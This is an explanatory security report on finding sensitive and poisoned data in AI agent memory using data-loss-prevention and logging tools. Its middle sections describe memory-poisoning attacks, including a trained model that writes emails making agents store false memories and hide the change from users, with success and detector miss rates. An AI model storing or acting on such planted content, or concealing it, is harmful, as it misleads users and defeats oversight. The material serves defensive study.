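# Scanning AI Agent Memory with Logging and Data-Loss-Prevention Tools: What Detection Catches and Misses

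## What are agent memory, logging and data-loss prevention?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and acts over several steps for a user. A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, because each session starts with an empty context (the text the model can draw on when it answers). Developers therefore give agents a memory, which is information stored outside the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) that the agent can use in later sessions. Each stored item, such as a preference, a fact about a customer or a summary of last week's work, is called a memory record.

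Memory records create two security problems. They can hold data that nobody should have kept, such as passwords or medical details. They can also hold false facts or instructions that an outsider caused the agent to store (memory poisoning). Many organisations already run two kinds of tool that might help. Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools search files and network traffic for sensitive data. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules on them. Both predate agent memory, and how well they work on it depends first on what the memory consists of.

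### Forms of agent memory

The simplest form of agent memory is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory of files that the company's model, Claude, can create, read, update and delete, and that persists between sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes two kinds of memory in Claude Code, the company's coding agent: CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions that people write, and "auto memory", which holds notes that Claude writes from a user's corrections and preferences. An investigator who finds an odd sentence in a CLAUDE.md file can start by asking which person wrote it, but one in the automatic notes might come from anything the model has read. Developers can export memory files, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* points out, and any ordinary file scanner can open them.

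Other agents keep a database of facts. Docker's *Memory Tool* uses SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, and saves each memory as a value under a key. Users can optionally assign categories to memories and search them by keyword. By default, the file is in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, so a company with two hundred developers may have a separate memory database on each developer's laptop.

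A vector store holds passages of text together with their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To find relevant records, the software computes the embedding of the current question and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A question about whom to pay can therefore retrieve a record about a "remittance contact", even though the two share no keyword.

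The last common form is the conversation summary. When a session ends or the context is nearly full, the agent condenses the history and saves the result. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this compaction in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, which studied two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In HERMES, compaction starts at only 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text. The prompts that govern compaction typically don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a summary can combine text from a stranger's web page with text from the user without showing which is which.

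A record's storage format is a poor guide to what the record does once the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues sort long-term memory by content into facts, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures, which are reusable sets of steps that the agent loads and follows. They consider procedures the most serious target for an attacker because a procedure directly governs what the agent does next.

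### The life of one record

In a hypothetical case, a clerk in a manufacturer's purchasing office asks the office's AI agent on 2 March to compare delivery terms from several packaging suppliers, including Northgate Packaging. An attacker has altered the contact section of Northgate's web page to give a new email address for payment queries and changes of bank details. The new line looks like ordinary contact information, and nothing on the page addresses the agent or gives it an order.

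In the first step, the write, the agent stores one sentence saying that Northgate's payment queries go to this address. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for every session, includes an instruction to save information that may be useful later, and the agent judges that a supplier's payment contact qualifies. A standing policy like this is one of four write channels that Dash and colleagues describe. An agent may also store something because a text contains an explicit instruction to do so, because compaction includes the content in a summary, or because the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. The model decides what to store in every case except the explicit instruction, where the instruction's writer decides. Typically, no step validates the model's decision before the content is stored.

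The record sits in memory for three weeks. Ideally it carries its provenance, meaning the page it came from, the session, the author and any later changes. In its guidance on securing agents, Microsoft advises developers to label every memory entry with source, identity, timestamp and model version. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems. Without such a mechanism, the false contact can't be distinguished from one the clerk typed in.

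Retrieval happens on 23 March, when another clerk asks the agent to settle a Northgate invoice. An agent like OpenClaw searches its memory through a tool call, a request by the model to run an outside function. HERMES's software instead copies the stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the model has the record before anyone asks about Northgate. This implicit retrieval involves no tool call by the model, so a log of tool calls will not show it.

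The agent then emails the stored address to confirm the account number, the attacker replies with a different number, and the agent prepares a payment to that account. By this time the attacker may have restored the web page. The outgoing email looks like routine correspondence with a supplier.

Dash and colleagues ran a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, one class of which used plausible false facts like the Northgate contact. In that class, OpenClaw stored the false fact in 8.33% of cases and HERMES in 64.50%. Once stored, the fact influenced a related later session in 5.93% of cases on OpenClaw and 42.12% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the software around the model. The researchers attribute it to HERMES's freer policy on what to save and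 its automatic retrieval. The rates could be quite different with another model.

### Sensitive content and poisoned content

Microsoft's guidance recommends treating agent memory both as high-value data and as a "control plane", a part of the system that directs how the rest behaves. A scanner may therefore be used to protect the data or to protect the system's behavior, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

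Sensitive data is a confidentiality problem, because the harm comes when the wrong person or agent reads it. DLP tools can often detect it from the text alone, since access keys and card numbers have regular formats. Microsoft lists credentials, API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), payment data and government identity numbers as things to block from memory altogether. For health, race, religion and politics, it advises that an agent store only what the user has explicitly provided, and never its own inferences. That rule is harder to enforce by scanning, since a remark about which holidays somebody takes off can suggest their religion without naming it. Attackers are also interested in sensitive data. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes one in which an adversary uses a language model to collect credentials that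 were unintentionally included in a retrieval database from internal documents.

Poisoning is an integrity problem. Whether a record is poisoned depends on whether its content is true, who supplied it and what it will cause the agent to do, and it may be impossible to determine any of these from the text alone. The Northgate record contains a company name and an email address. A DLP rule that flags email addresses would flag it, but would also flag Northgate's genuine contact, whose address might differ by only a few letters. To tell them apart, someone has to call the supplier, trace the record to its source, or notice that the agent is about to change a bank account.

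Dash and colleagues call a poisoning attack "strong-signal" when the incoming text has detectable markers, such as an explicit command to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login. They call attacks without such markers "weak-signal". In one weak-signal example, a network document presents a false login site as standard procedure, and the agent stores it as company policy.

Two public classifications name this problem. OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, includes Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) in its top ten for agentic applications. The category covers attacker-controlled content that corrupts memory or context the system continues to trust. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry (ATLAS technique AML.T0080) covers attempts to "manipulate the context used by an AI agent's large language model" so that the agent's behaviour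 changes persistently. MITRE's *Memory* entry defines a sub-technique for changes that carry over into future chat sessions, and another sub-technique covers instructions that stay within a single long conversation.

The cases behind these labels vary in their aims. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry describes MemoryTrap, a weakness that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code. A developer cloned a code repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's persistent memory and influenced its system prompt, where it could affect other projects even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that path in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found a use closer to advertising, in which companies hid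 instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make the assistant of anyone who clicked remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft mapped this to AML.T0080. The July 2026 version of ATLAS still grades the technique as "Demonstrated" rather than "Realized", which looks out of date given that companies were already trying it on real users.

### What DLP was built to do

Data-loss prevention grew out of a worry that organisations kept losing customer and company data. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, advised these organisations to find out what sensitive data they held, how they controlled it and how to stop it leaking. The field still divides the work by where the data is. ISACA's *Data Loss Prevention* lists the usual three areas: data at rest, data in motion and data in use.

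Data at rest is data in storage. A DLP tool scans file servers, databases and cloud drives for sensitive data, such as a spreadsheet of card numbers in a shared folder. Data in motion is data crossing a network. The tool inspects this traffic, including outgoing email, where it leaves the organisation. Data in use is data that somebody is handling on a computer, where software watches for actions such as copying a file to a USB stick, printing it or capturing the screen. When the tool finds a match, it can alert a person, redact the sensitive part or block the action.

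Agent memory fits the first two areas fairly well. A memory file is data at rest, and a record on its way to a remote model or a hosted database is data in motion, provided the tool can read the traffic. Memory fits data in use poorly, because loading a record into an agent's context does not involve the kind of copying, printing or capturing that these tools were built to detect. A larger limit is that DLP rules check whether a text contains data of a listed kind in a place where policy forbids it, which cannot establish whether a supplier's address is correct.

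### Log events, SIEMs and detection rules

Logs record what happened, whereas a DLP scan examines content. A log event is an entry a program writes when something happens, normally with the time, the user or program, the action, the object and the outcome. With thorough logging, the Northgate case would produce at least four log events: the agent fetched a web page on 2 March, created a memory record a moment later, read that record on 23 March, and sent an email the same day.

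These events may come from four different programs, and none of them is suspicious alone. A SIEM gathers them in one place, converts them to a common format, and applies detection rules, which are stored conditions that raise an alert when met. A simple rule covers one kind of event and might fire whenever an agent deletes more than fifty memory records in an hour. A correlation rule combines several kinds. For Northgate, it could fire when an agent writes to an address that it took from memory, the memory record came from an outside web page, and the same session involves bank details.

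Such a correlation rule works only if the logged events include the fields it tests. If the log shows only that record 4471 was created at 10:42, the rule can't check the record's source. Microsoft advises developers to log every time a memory is created, read, updated or deleted, with identity, timestamp, source and provenance, and to send the logs to a SIEM. Its worked example uses Microsoft's own products, Purview for audit events and Sentinel as the SIEM, so the guidance is partly promotional, but the same fields would be useful in any system.

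### Three measures of a detector

Any of these tools will miss some bad records and flag some harmless ones. Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 records, of which 20 are poisoned. The counts here are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of poisoned records that the scanner flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Research papers often call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that the scanner flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 14 of 63, or about 22%, so nearly four in five alerts are false alarms. Precision falls further as poisoned records become rarer.

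A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a scanner that flags every record detects 100% of the bad ones. Both rates also depend on what the testers counted. Some researchers count stored records and others count whole sessions, while Dash and colleagues tested detectors on incoming text before the agent had stored anything. When one session reads dozens of records, a 5% false-positive rate per record and a 5% rate per session can produce very different numbers of false alarms to review.

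## Where can a security team see memory being written, stored and read?

A security team could inspect a memory record at five points: in the incoming content, when the record is written, in storage, when it is retrieved, and in the action the agent then takes. Most companies already have tools at the first and last points, such as email filters and payment logs. They have much less coverage of the three points in between, where a line on a supplier's web page becomes something the agent treats as knowledge.

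### The five points of inspection

Email gateways and web proxies, which filter a company's traffic, inspect content before the agent reads it. Gateways receive the full text of an email and check it for malware, spam and forged senders. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that an email with a false fact can pass every authentication test if it comes from a compromised account or a domain that the attacker legitimately owns. The agent often has less information than the gateway, because the mailbox interfaces that agents use return the sender, subject and body without the raw authentication data. A web proxy's coverage depends on where the agent runs. A hosted agent fetches pages from its vendor's servers, so the company's proxy doesn't receive them.

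If an agent uses a dedicated memory tool, a log of its tool calls can contain the text, time and session of each write. Memory can also be written without such a tool. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* lists four routes into memory: user input, tool outputs, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which software merges or rewrites older records. AWS warns developers against validating only the user input that arrives through the public interface, because the other three routes bypass that check. A logger attached only to the public interface would miss the same writes.

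A DLP tool can inspect memory most easily when it is at rest in the store. The tool can open a memory file or query a database and read every record, including those written before anyone turned on logging. In a vector store, it has to scan the text passages, because a card-number pattern can't match an embedding. A scan normally shows a record's current text but not where it came from. Nightly scans also miss any record that the agent creates and deletes between them.

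A security team can see retrieval when the agent searches its memory through a tool call. In implicit retrieval, the surrounding software adds memory to the prompt without a tool call, so that software has to log it. A company that runs its own agents can also route model requests through a gateway that records the full prompt, including any retrieved memory. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* recommends checking memory for malicious content again when it is retrieved, though this slows retrieval.

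The agent's final action is the best-logged step, because mail servers log outgoing messages and payment systems log payments whether or not an agent is involved. In the Northgate case, the mail server's log would show a message to the attacker's address on 23 March, but it has no field for the memory record that supplied the address. Investigators can sometimes infer a poisoned memory from the sequence of tool calls, but that is much harder than following an identifier from one log to the next.

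### A usable memory event

A security team can follow a record through these points only if every write and read produces an event in a consistent format. Ten fields are enough for most investigations. The table shows them for the write on 2 March, with invented identifiers.

| Field | What it contains | Northgate example |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | An identifier that stays the same when the text changes | 4471 |
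| User | The person the agent is working for | purchasing-clerk-07 |
| Agent | The agent and its version | purchasing-agent, 3.2 |
| Session | The session in which the operation happened | S-20931 |
| Time | Date and time, with time zone | 2 March, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Operation | Create, read, update or delete | create |
| Source type | The kind of source, with its address or message ID | web page, Northgate contact page |
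| Source trust | A level that fixed rules assign | untrusted, external |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the text | begins 9f2c71 |
| Parent records | Records from which the agent made this one | none |

On 23 March the software would log a read of record 4471 in a new session, and the mail server would log the outgoing email. If the mail event includes the session ID, the security team can use a SIEM to join the two events, look up the original write, and see that the recipient's address may have come from an external web page.

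Rules outside the model should assign the trust level, because a model that has accepted a false contact may also accept a claim that the contact is genuine. The rules can be crude, such as labeling text that a signed-in employee typed "trusted" and anything from the open web "untrusted".

The content hash is a short string that software computes from the text, and any change to the text changes the hash. It lets an investigator confirm that the record the agent read on 23 March was the one it wrote on 2 March, without copying possibly sensitive text into the SIEM. Investigators can't search hashes for an email address, though, and two records that differ by a comma have unrelated hashes. An ordinary hash also protects short secrets badly, because someone who suspects that a record contains only a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possibilities and compare. Computing the hash with a secret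 key prevents this. Investigators still need access to the text somewhere, ideally in a store with tighter permissions than the SIEM.

Parent records let a security team trace a false memory into the summaries an agent made from it. If record 4471 turns out to be false, the team can find those summaries by searching for every record that lists 4471 as a parent, then repeat the search to find summaries of those summaries. Microsoft calls this tracking the "blast radius". Deleting only the original could leave the false address in three other places.

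### Why provenance has to be captured at the write

When the agent creates record 4471, the software around it has the clerk's request, the several suppliers' pages it just fetched, and the order in which everything arrived. Three weeks later that context is gone. An investigator could search old web logs for the email address, and this might work because the agent copied the address exactly. But if the agent had stored "Northgate handles bank changes by email", there might be no page with those words.

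The session ID logged with a memory write can identify a different conversation from the one where the attack began. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack, based on reports from outside security researchers, in which a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions and nothing happens. Days later, an ordinary message in an unrelated conversation triggers those instructions, and the assistant changes its memory. A log of the write would identify the later conversation, where the user did nothing unusual, so an investigator would also need a link to the earlier conversation that involved the document.

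Summaries lose provenance fastest, because compaction can blend trusted and untrusted text. An agent might condense thirty records into one paragraph when one of the records came from a stranger's web page. Unless the software keeps a list of the source records, the paragraph appears to come only from the agent. The software can also use that list to give the summary the trust level of its least trusted source.

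Summaries can be designed to keep their sources. A Microsoft notice, reposted in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, describes a feature that summarises emails, chats and meeting transcripts into memories, each with source links that the user can review. These links help users who check them, but they would help a security team more if they were also recorded in the audit log, and the notice doesn't say they will be.

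Even as a memory is being written, its source can only be identified approximately. The software can record what was in the model's context, but it can't reliably determine which passage the model relied on. The cautious approach is to label each record with the least trusted source in the context. For an agent that browses the web all day, nearly every record would be labeled untrusted, and a detection rule based on that label would fire constantly. Listing the pages in the context would still help an investigator by narrowing the search to perhaps six pages.

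### What products record

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, keeps the record of a memory change separate from the memory's text. In June 2026 Microsoft described an audit field called MemoryUpdated as a way to see when memory changes. Analysts can query the field in Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection product, and in Sentinel, its SIEM, and combine it with other data to build alerts. Microsoft describes full traceability, from the source content to the memory to later answers, as a goal.

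*Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide by a Microsoft employee, explains that Copilot stores each memory as a contact card in CopilotMemory, a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Compliance staff can retrieve the cards with eDiscovery, a search tool for collecting evidence, though filtering by item type also returns the user's real contacts. eDiscovery does not return the custom instructions that users write themselves, and Microsoft notes that users have to export these by hand. An analyst who gets an alert that a memory changed therefore needs a second tool, eDiscovery, and probably a colleague with different permissions, to read the new text. Recovering the earlier wording is harder still, although Microsoft (2026) planned to add past versions of memories in September.

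Microsoft's documents disagree about what its audit logs record. Microsoft states in its FAQ for administrators that memory actions create no audit entries in Purview, its compliance suite, but that answer probably predates the MemoryUpdated field. Microsoft has also listed prompt content among the audit data sent to Defender, whereas davidrobbins writes that audit logs omit the text of prompts and responses. The schema published in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* supports davidrobbins, since an event contains message IDs, message sizes and references to the files Copilot opened, but no field for message text. A team can check what its own account logs by saving a harmless test memory and looking for it in the logs.

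The file references may show which documents Copilot opened in the conversation that changed the memory. Web sources are harder to trace. Microsoft's sample event for a Bing chat lists the web search only by the name of a plug-in, with no page addresses, so a source like Northgate's website might be impossible to trace.

Sentinel can also take in events from other companies' agents, once someone converts them to a common format. Microsoft's schema for agent events, at version 0.1.0, has fields for the user, session, model, tool and the agent's "thought process", but none for memory. A team could put the memory operation in a free-text field and the record ID in a catch-all field for additional data. Its detection rules would then depend on its own choice of fields, and rules written by others probably wouldn't work.

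AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises customers to send memory access events to CloudWatch, Amazon's logging service. It recommends alarms for an agent that writes unusually often or tries to read a partition belonging to another user or group. The guidance doesn't specify whether these events include a memory's text, but an auditor can retrieve the memory records from AgentCore Memory, Amazon's hosted memory service. When AgentCore consolidates memories, it marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of changes.

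AWS also recommends signing sensitive records. When the software writes a record, it computes a code from the text and a secret key. It computes the code again when it reads the record, and a mismatch means somebody altered the record in between. This catches poisoning only when the attacker tampers with the store directly, though AWS presents it as a way to catch poisoning before it influences a decision. The Northgate record would pass the check, because the agent wrote the false address through the normal route and the software signed it.

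Companies that build their own agents can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how programs report their activity. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation with its timing and attributes. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI now cover retrieval and memory operations but are still in "Development" status, so names and fields may change.

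Latitude, a vendor whose monitoring product accepts these spans, lists operations for creating, updating, deleting and searching memory. Deleting without a record ID wipes the entire store, so it probably deserves its own alert. Each span should also identify the store. Under Latitude's rule, two users share a store only if each should see what the other writes. One clerk's session created the Northgate record and another's retrieved it, so everyone else who shares the store may also have received the false address. The store ID can help investigators identify those users.

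Developers have to turn on content capture to see how a memory's text changed, as Latitude explains. In February 2026, OpenTelemetry contributor nagkumar91 wrote a draft that adds logging for Mem0, a widely used memory service. It also logs the text only if the developer opts in. The draft records both adding and editing a memory as "update_memory", so a rule that watches for "create_memory" would miss every new record in Mem0.

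Buyers of a hosted assistant from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google should ask the vendor whether a change to memory produces an event and whether the compliance interface returns the memory's text. You can't determine either from an export of conversations. In Copilot, for instance, a saved memory remains after the user deletes the chat it came from.

### Memory files on employees' machines

Local memory files are often outside all of these systems. For example, an agent on a developer's laptop may keep its memory in text files that no central log covers. Zhang and colleagues used an attack they call MemGhost to test how a single email can affect such files.

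The attacker in their study knows the victim's email address, sends one message and gets no feedback. To succeed, the email has to make the agent store a false memory, keep the agent's reply from revealing this, and affect the agent's behaviour in a later session. The researchers trained a small language model to write such emails by testing its drafts on a simulated agent and rewarding those that changed the agent's memory files without the change showing in its reply. An equally good write received five times the reward if it went into a file the agent loads in every session. The training therefore favours files that the agent later reads without a tool call.

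Their benchmark, WhisperBench, contains 108 false memories on subjects such as health, money and cybersecurity. In each case, a real mail server delivers the attack email among harmless ones, and the agent checks the inbox. Either the user asks for the check (foreground) or a scheduler triggers it while the user is away. A new session then opens with a question whose answer the false memory should affect. The researchers used 52 cases for training and 56 for testing. In a further test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done.

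| Agent and model | Inbox check | Stored | Hidden from user | Stored, hidden and effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground, user asks for a report | 67.9% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
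| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground, user asks for a report | 33.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |

Asking for a report made a large difference on OpenClaw. The agent still stored the false memory in about two thirds of cases, but it nearly always gave the user some sign of the attack. On Sonnet 4.6, the attack still succeeded in nearly a quarter of cases. Asking for a report also works only if somebody reads the reply, so it is a poor safeguard for background checks.

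These rates probably overstate the danger of an arbitrary false fact. The researchers began with 200 candidate memories and kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour when inserted directly. They also assumed the email had already passed the spam filter. Simple handwritten attacks never achieved full success against either GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the results depend on an attacker willing to train a model for the attack.

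Zhang and colleagues also ran two detectors against MemGhost. DataSentinel, which inspects each incoming email for injected instructions, missed 91.59% of attacks. AgentDoG, which audits a full trace of the agent's steps against the user's request, missed 40.38% on the Claude Code SDK and 93.46% on OpenClaw, where having the full trace was clearly not enough. The results include no false-positive rates, so the lower miss rate on the Claude Code SDK is hard to judge. The miss rates also can't come from the 56 test cases alone (91.59% corresponds to 98 of 107), so the detectors may have faced some of the emails' training cases too. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues write that memory filters and content tagging reduce these attacks without stopping them, but their results section has no test of either.

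A company can see some memory activity by monitoring the agent's memory files. Endpoint software, which many companies already run on laptops, can report that a program changed MEMORY.md at 10:42, but agents edit their memory all the time, so the change looks normal. If the company also kept a central copy of each version, the security team could see which sentence was added and when. To link that sentence to a source such as an email, the team would also need the agent's own trace, which may exist only on the same laptop.

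### Accounts, traffic and services outside the company's control

An employee who pastes work documents into a personal AI account may create memories that the company can't search or delete. The company has no administrator rights over the account and receives no audit log from it. Blocking the service on the office network doesn't remove what the account already holds, and the employee can still use the service from a phone.

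Network DLP can monitor traffic that leaves a company laptop, but that traffic is normally encrypted. Without decryption, the tool shows roughly which server the laptop contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Some companies install their own certificate on employees' machines so that a proxy can decrypt and inspect the content. The proxy can then capture what the employee typed and what the assistant answered, but if the vendor's software later turns the conversation into a memory on its own servers, that write never crosses the company's network. This is probably common, since Microsoft notes that memory events usually happen separately from the user's interactions.

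Third-party memory services make it harder to connect a memory write with a later action. An agent may run on one company's servers, call a second company's model and keep its memory with a third, so a security team needs the same session ID in all three sets of logs. Moving memory to a separate system does not by itself prevent an attack. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the agents' own memory files and used Mem0 instead, the attack succeeded in 85.7% of background cases on both OpenClaw and HERMES.

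## How well do data-loss-prevention tools find sensitive data in memory?

A DLP tool that can open a memory store still has to decide which records contain sensitive data. Vendors use five main methods, and many products combine several. Suppose the purchasing agent from the Northgate case has stored four more records:

- "The office card for packaging orders is 4111 1111 1111 1111."
- "The key for the freight portal is", followed by a working API key.
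- "Avoid Tuesday mornings for Priya, she's at the renal unit."
- "The Leeds factory closes in September and packing moves to Gdansk."

The agent wrote the note about Priya after reading an email in which she told her manager she had started dialysis. It condensed a twelve-page confidential plan into the sentence about the factory.

### Patterns and checksums

A pattern rule describes the shape of the data. A rule for card numbers might match any run of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces. Order numbers and parcel numbers often have the same shape, so the tool then applies the Luhn check, a formula that card issuers build into their numbers to catch typing errors. The number in the office card record is one that payment companies publish for testing, and the check on it goes like this:

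1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Here those digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which become 8 and seven 2s.
2. If a doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9. None is in this case.
3. Add up all the digits. The doubled ones give 8 + 14 = 22, and the eight remaining 1s bring the total to 30.
4. If the total divides evenly by 10, the number passes. 30 does.

Changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail the Luhn check. But about one in ten random digit strings passes, so a memory store with 1,000 sixteen-digit order numbers would produce about 100 false matches. Many tools therefore also require a nearby word such as "card" or "payment".

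Requiring context words can also cause a tool to miss genuine data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, examined AI4Privacy, a public set of synthetic sentences containing personally identifiable information (PII). Of the card numbers marked as genuine in both the dataset's labels and their own stricter labels, only 29.3% appeared with a word that named the category, so a rule requiring such a word would have missed about 70%. Accepting looser words, such as "payment", would have lowered the miss rate to about 29%.

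API keys have no common format, but some vendors start theirs with a fixed prefix. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) notes that Anthropic's begin with "sk-ant-api03-". The study scanned posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 matches for API-key patterns from 101 agents. A match could be a made-up example rather than a real key. For keys without a known prefix, tools measure entropy, which is high when the characters of a string are hard to predict. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) trained a classifier to separate real keys from placeholders in users' chatbot prompts. Its two most useful features were entropy and the presence of digits.

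Neither feature helps with a memory like "the portal password is our street name plus 2026", which contains no key-like string. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing secret detectors look for credentials that appear as strings in code, and don't cover credentials embedded in natural-language instructions to an agent.

Pattern matching can't detect Priya's appointment or the factory closure because neither is written in a fixed format. A security team could add "renal" to a keyword list, but the rule would also flag every order from a renal equipment supplier.

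### Matching against known data

Exact matching searches for values the company has exported from selected columns of a database, such as customers' card numbers. The tool removes spaces and hyphens, hashes each value with a secret key, and keeps only the hashes. When it scans a memory record, it extracts anything shaped like a card number, cleans and hashes it the same way, and checks the result against the stored hashes.

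This method produces very few false alarms, because a random order number is unlikely to be a customer's card number. But it finds only what is in the table. The office card is probably in the finance department's records, so a table of customers' cards would miss it. A company could hash its own API keys and catch the freight portal key this way, provided somebody adds each new key to the table. The method misses a number with one digit changed, and it can't detect a reworded fact because there is no exact value to look up.

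Document fingerprinting works similarly on longer text. The tool splits a confidential document into short overlapping sequences of words, hashes each sequence, and stores some or all of the hashes. It then splits any new text the same way and counts the matching sequences.

Suppose the plan contained this sentence: "Subject to board approval, production at the Leeds site will cease by the end of September and packing will transfer to Gdansk." The agent's version has eleven words and so seven five-word sequences. None of them occurs in the original, so the fingerprint match is zero even though the record contains the most important fact in the plan. Matching shorter sequences would help a little ("September and packing" occurs in both) but would also flag a lot of harmless text. Even an exact copy of the sentence might go undetected, because many fingerprint rules trigger only when a text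 contains a minimum share of the document.

Summarising also removes sensitivity labels, because a label such as "Confidential" is normally attached to a file, and the agent saves its summary as a new record without the file's properties. Software that keeps a list of each summary's source records could give the summary the strictest of their labels, but a harmless summary of six documents would then be labelled confidential if one of the six was.

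### Models that read the surrounding text

A named-entity model finds names, addresses and similar items using the words around them. A recent example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each token against 33 labels. One label is for ordinary text. The other 32 cover eight categories, each with four labels for whether the token begins, continues or ends an item, or is the whole item. A final step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that a card number comes out as one item instead of four fragments.

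The eight categories are people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. The filter would probably mark the office card, the API key and Priya's name, but it has no category for a kidney condition or a factory closure. Marking Priya's name is little help to a security team, since the filter would also mark it in "Priya prefers morning calls". De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter can miss new credential formats and flag hashes and sample keys that only resemble secrets.

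The most flexible method is to give a language model the record and written definitions of what counts as sensitive, then ask it for a category. The definitions in *MemPrivacy* (2026), a system that screens text before it enters an agent's memory, treat religious beliefs and hotel room numbers as highly sensitive but exclude everyday spending, such as 86 yuan at a supermarket. A language model can work out that somebody who visits a renal unit every Tuesday probably has a kidney problem. It could also flag the factory record if its instructions covered unannounced closures, though it would need to be told whether the company had announced this one.

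No one ran these methods on the four records, so the table shows what to expect from how each method works.

| Method | Office card | API key | Priya's appointment | Factory closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, checksum and context words | Yes | If the format is known or the string looks random | No | No |
| Exact matching | If the card is in the table | If the key is in the table | No | No |
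| Document fingerprints | No | No | No | No, once condensed |
| Named-entity model | Yes | Usually | Only the name | No |
| Language model with definitions | Yes | Yes | Probably | If the definitions cover it |

Language models are slower and more expensive, and the company has to send them the data it is worried about. Hsu and Berlin propose running a small detector on all traffic and using expensive checks only on what it flags. This makes sense for card numbers, but it would miss Priya's record, because their small detector covers only 12 kinds of structured identifier and would never pass the record on to the language model. Memory records are short, and there are far fewer of them than network messages, so a company may be able to afford to run a language model on every write.

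### Measured detection rates

The most useful comparison is *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company ServiceNow. *REDACT* generated records in 25 languages and ran five detectors on 1,000 of them. Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, combines patterns with a conventional named-entity model. GLiNER is a named-entity model that accepts any list of categories. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate, with a maximum of 1. The "highly sensitive" group includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

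| Detector | F1, all data | Detection rate, highly sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

Presidio did worst on the most important data. It also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as a surname with an initial or the last four digits of an identity number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The Privacy Filter's 57% is misleadingly high, because much of it came from identity and account numbers, and the filter did poorly on categories such as religion. Newer language models may do better than the two tested.

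Precision matters as much as the detection rate in an office whose records are full of part numbers, which a detector can mistake for personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested detectors on tutoring dialogues, where ordinary arithmetic can look like an identifier. The best version of Presidio found 78.1% of the personal data, but about three in four of the Presidio versions' detections were wrong (precision of 0.23 to 0.25). Several language models had statistically comparable detection rates and far better precision.

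The precision of patterns depends heavily on the type of data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) used a hand-checked sample of pattern matches to estimate how many matches were real in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The estimates were about 77% for email addresses, 57% for IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network), and 22% for phone numbers.

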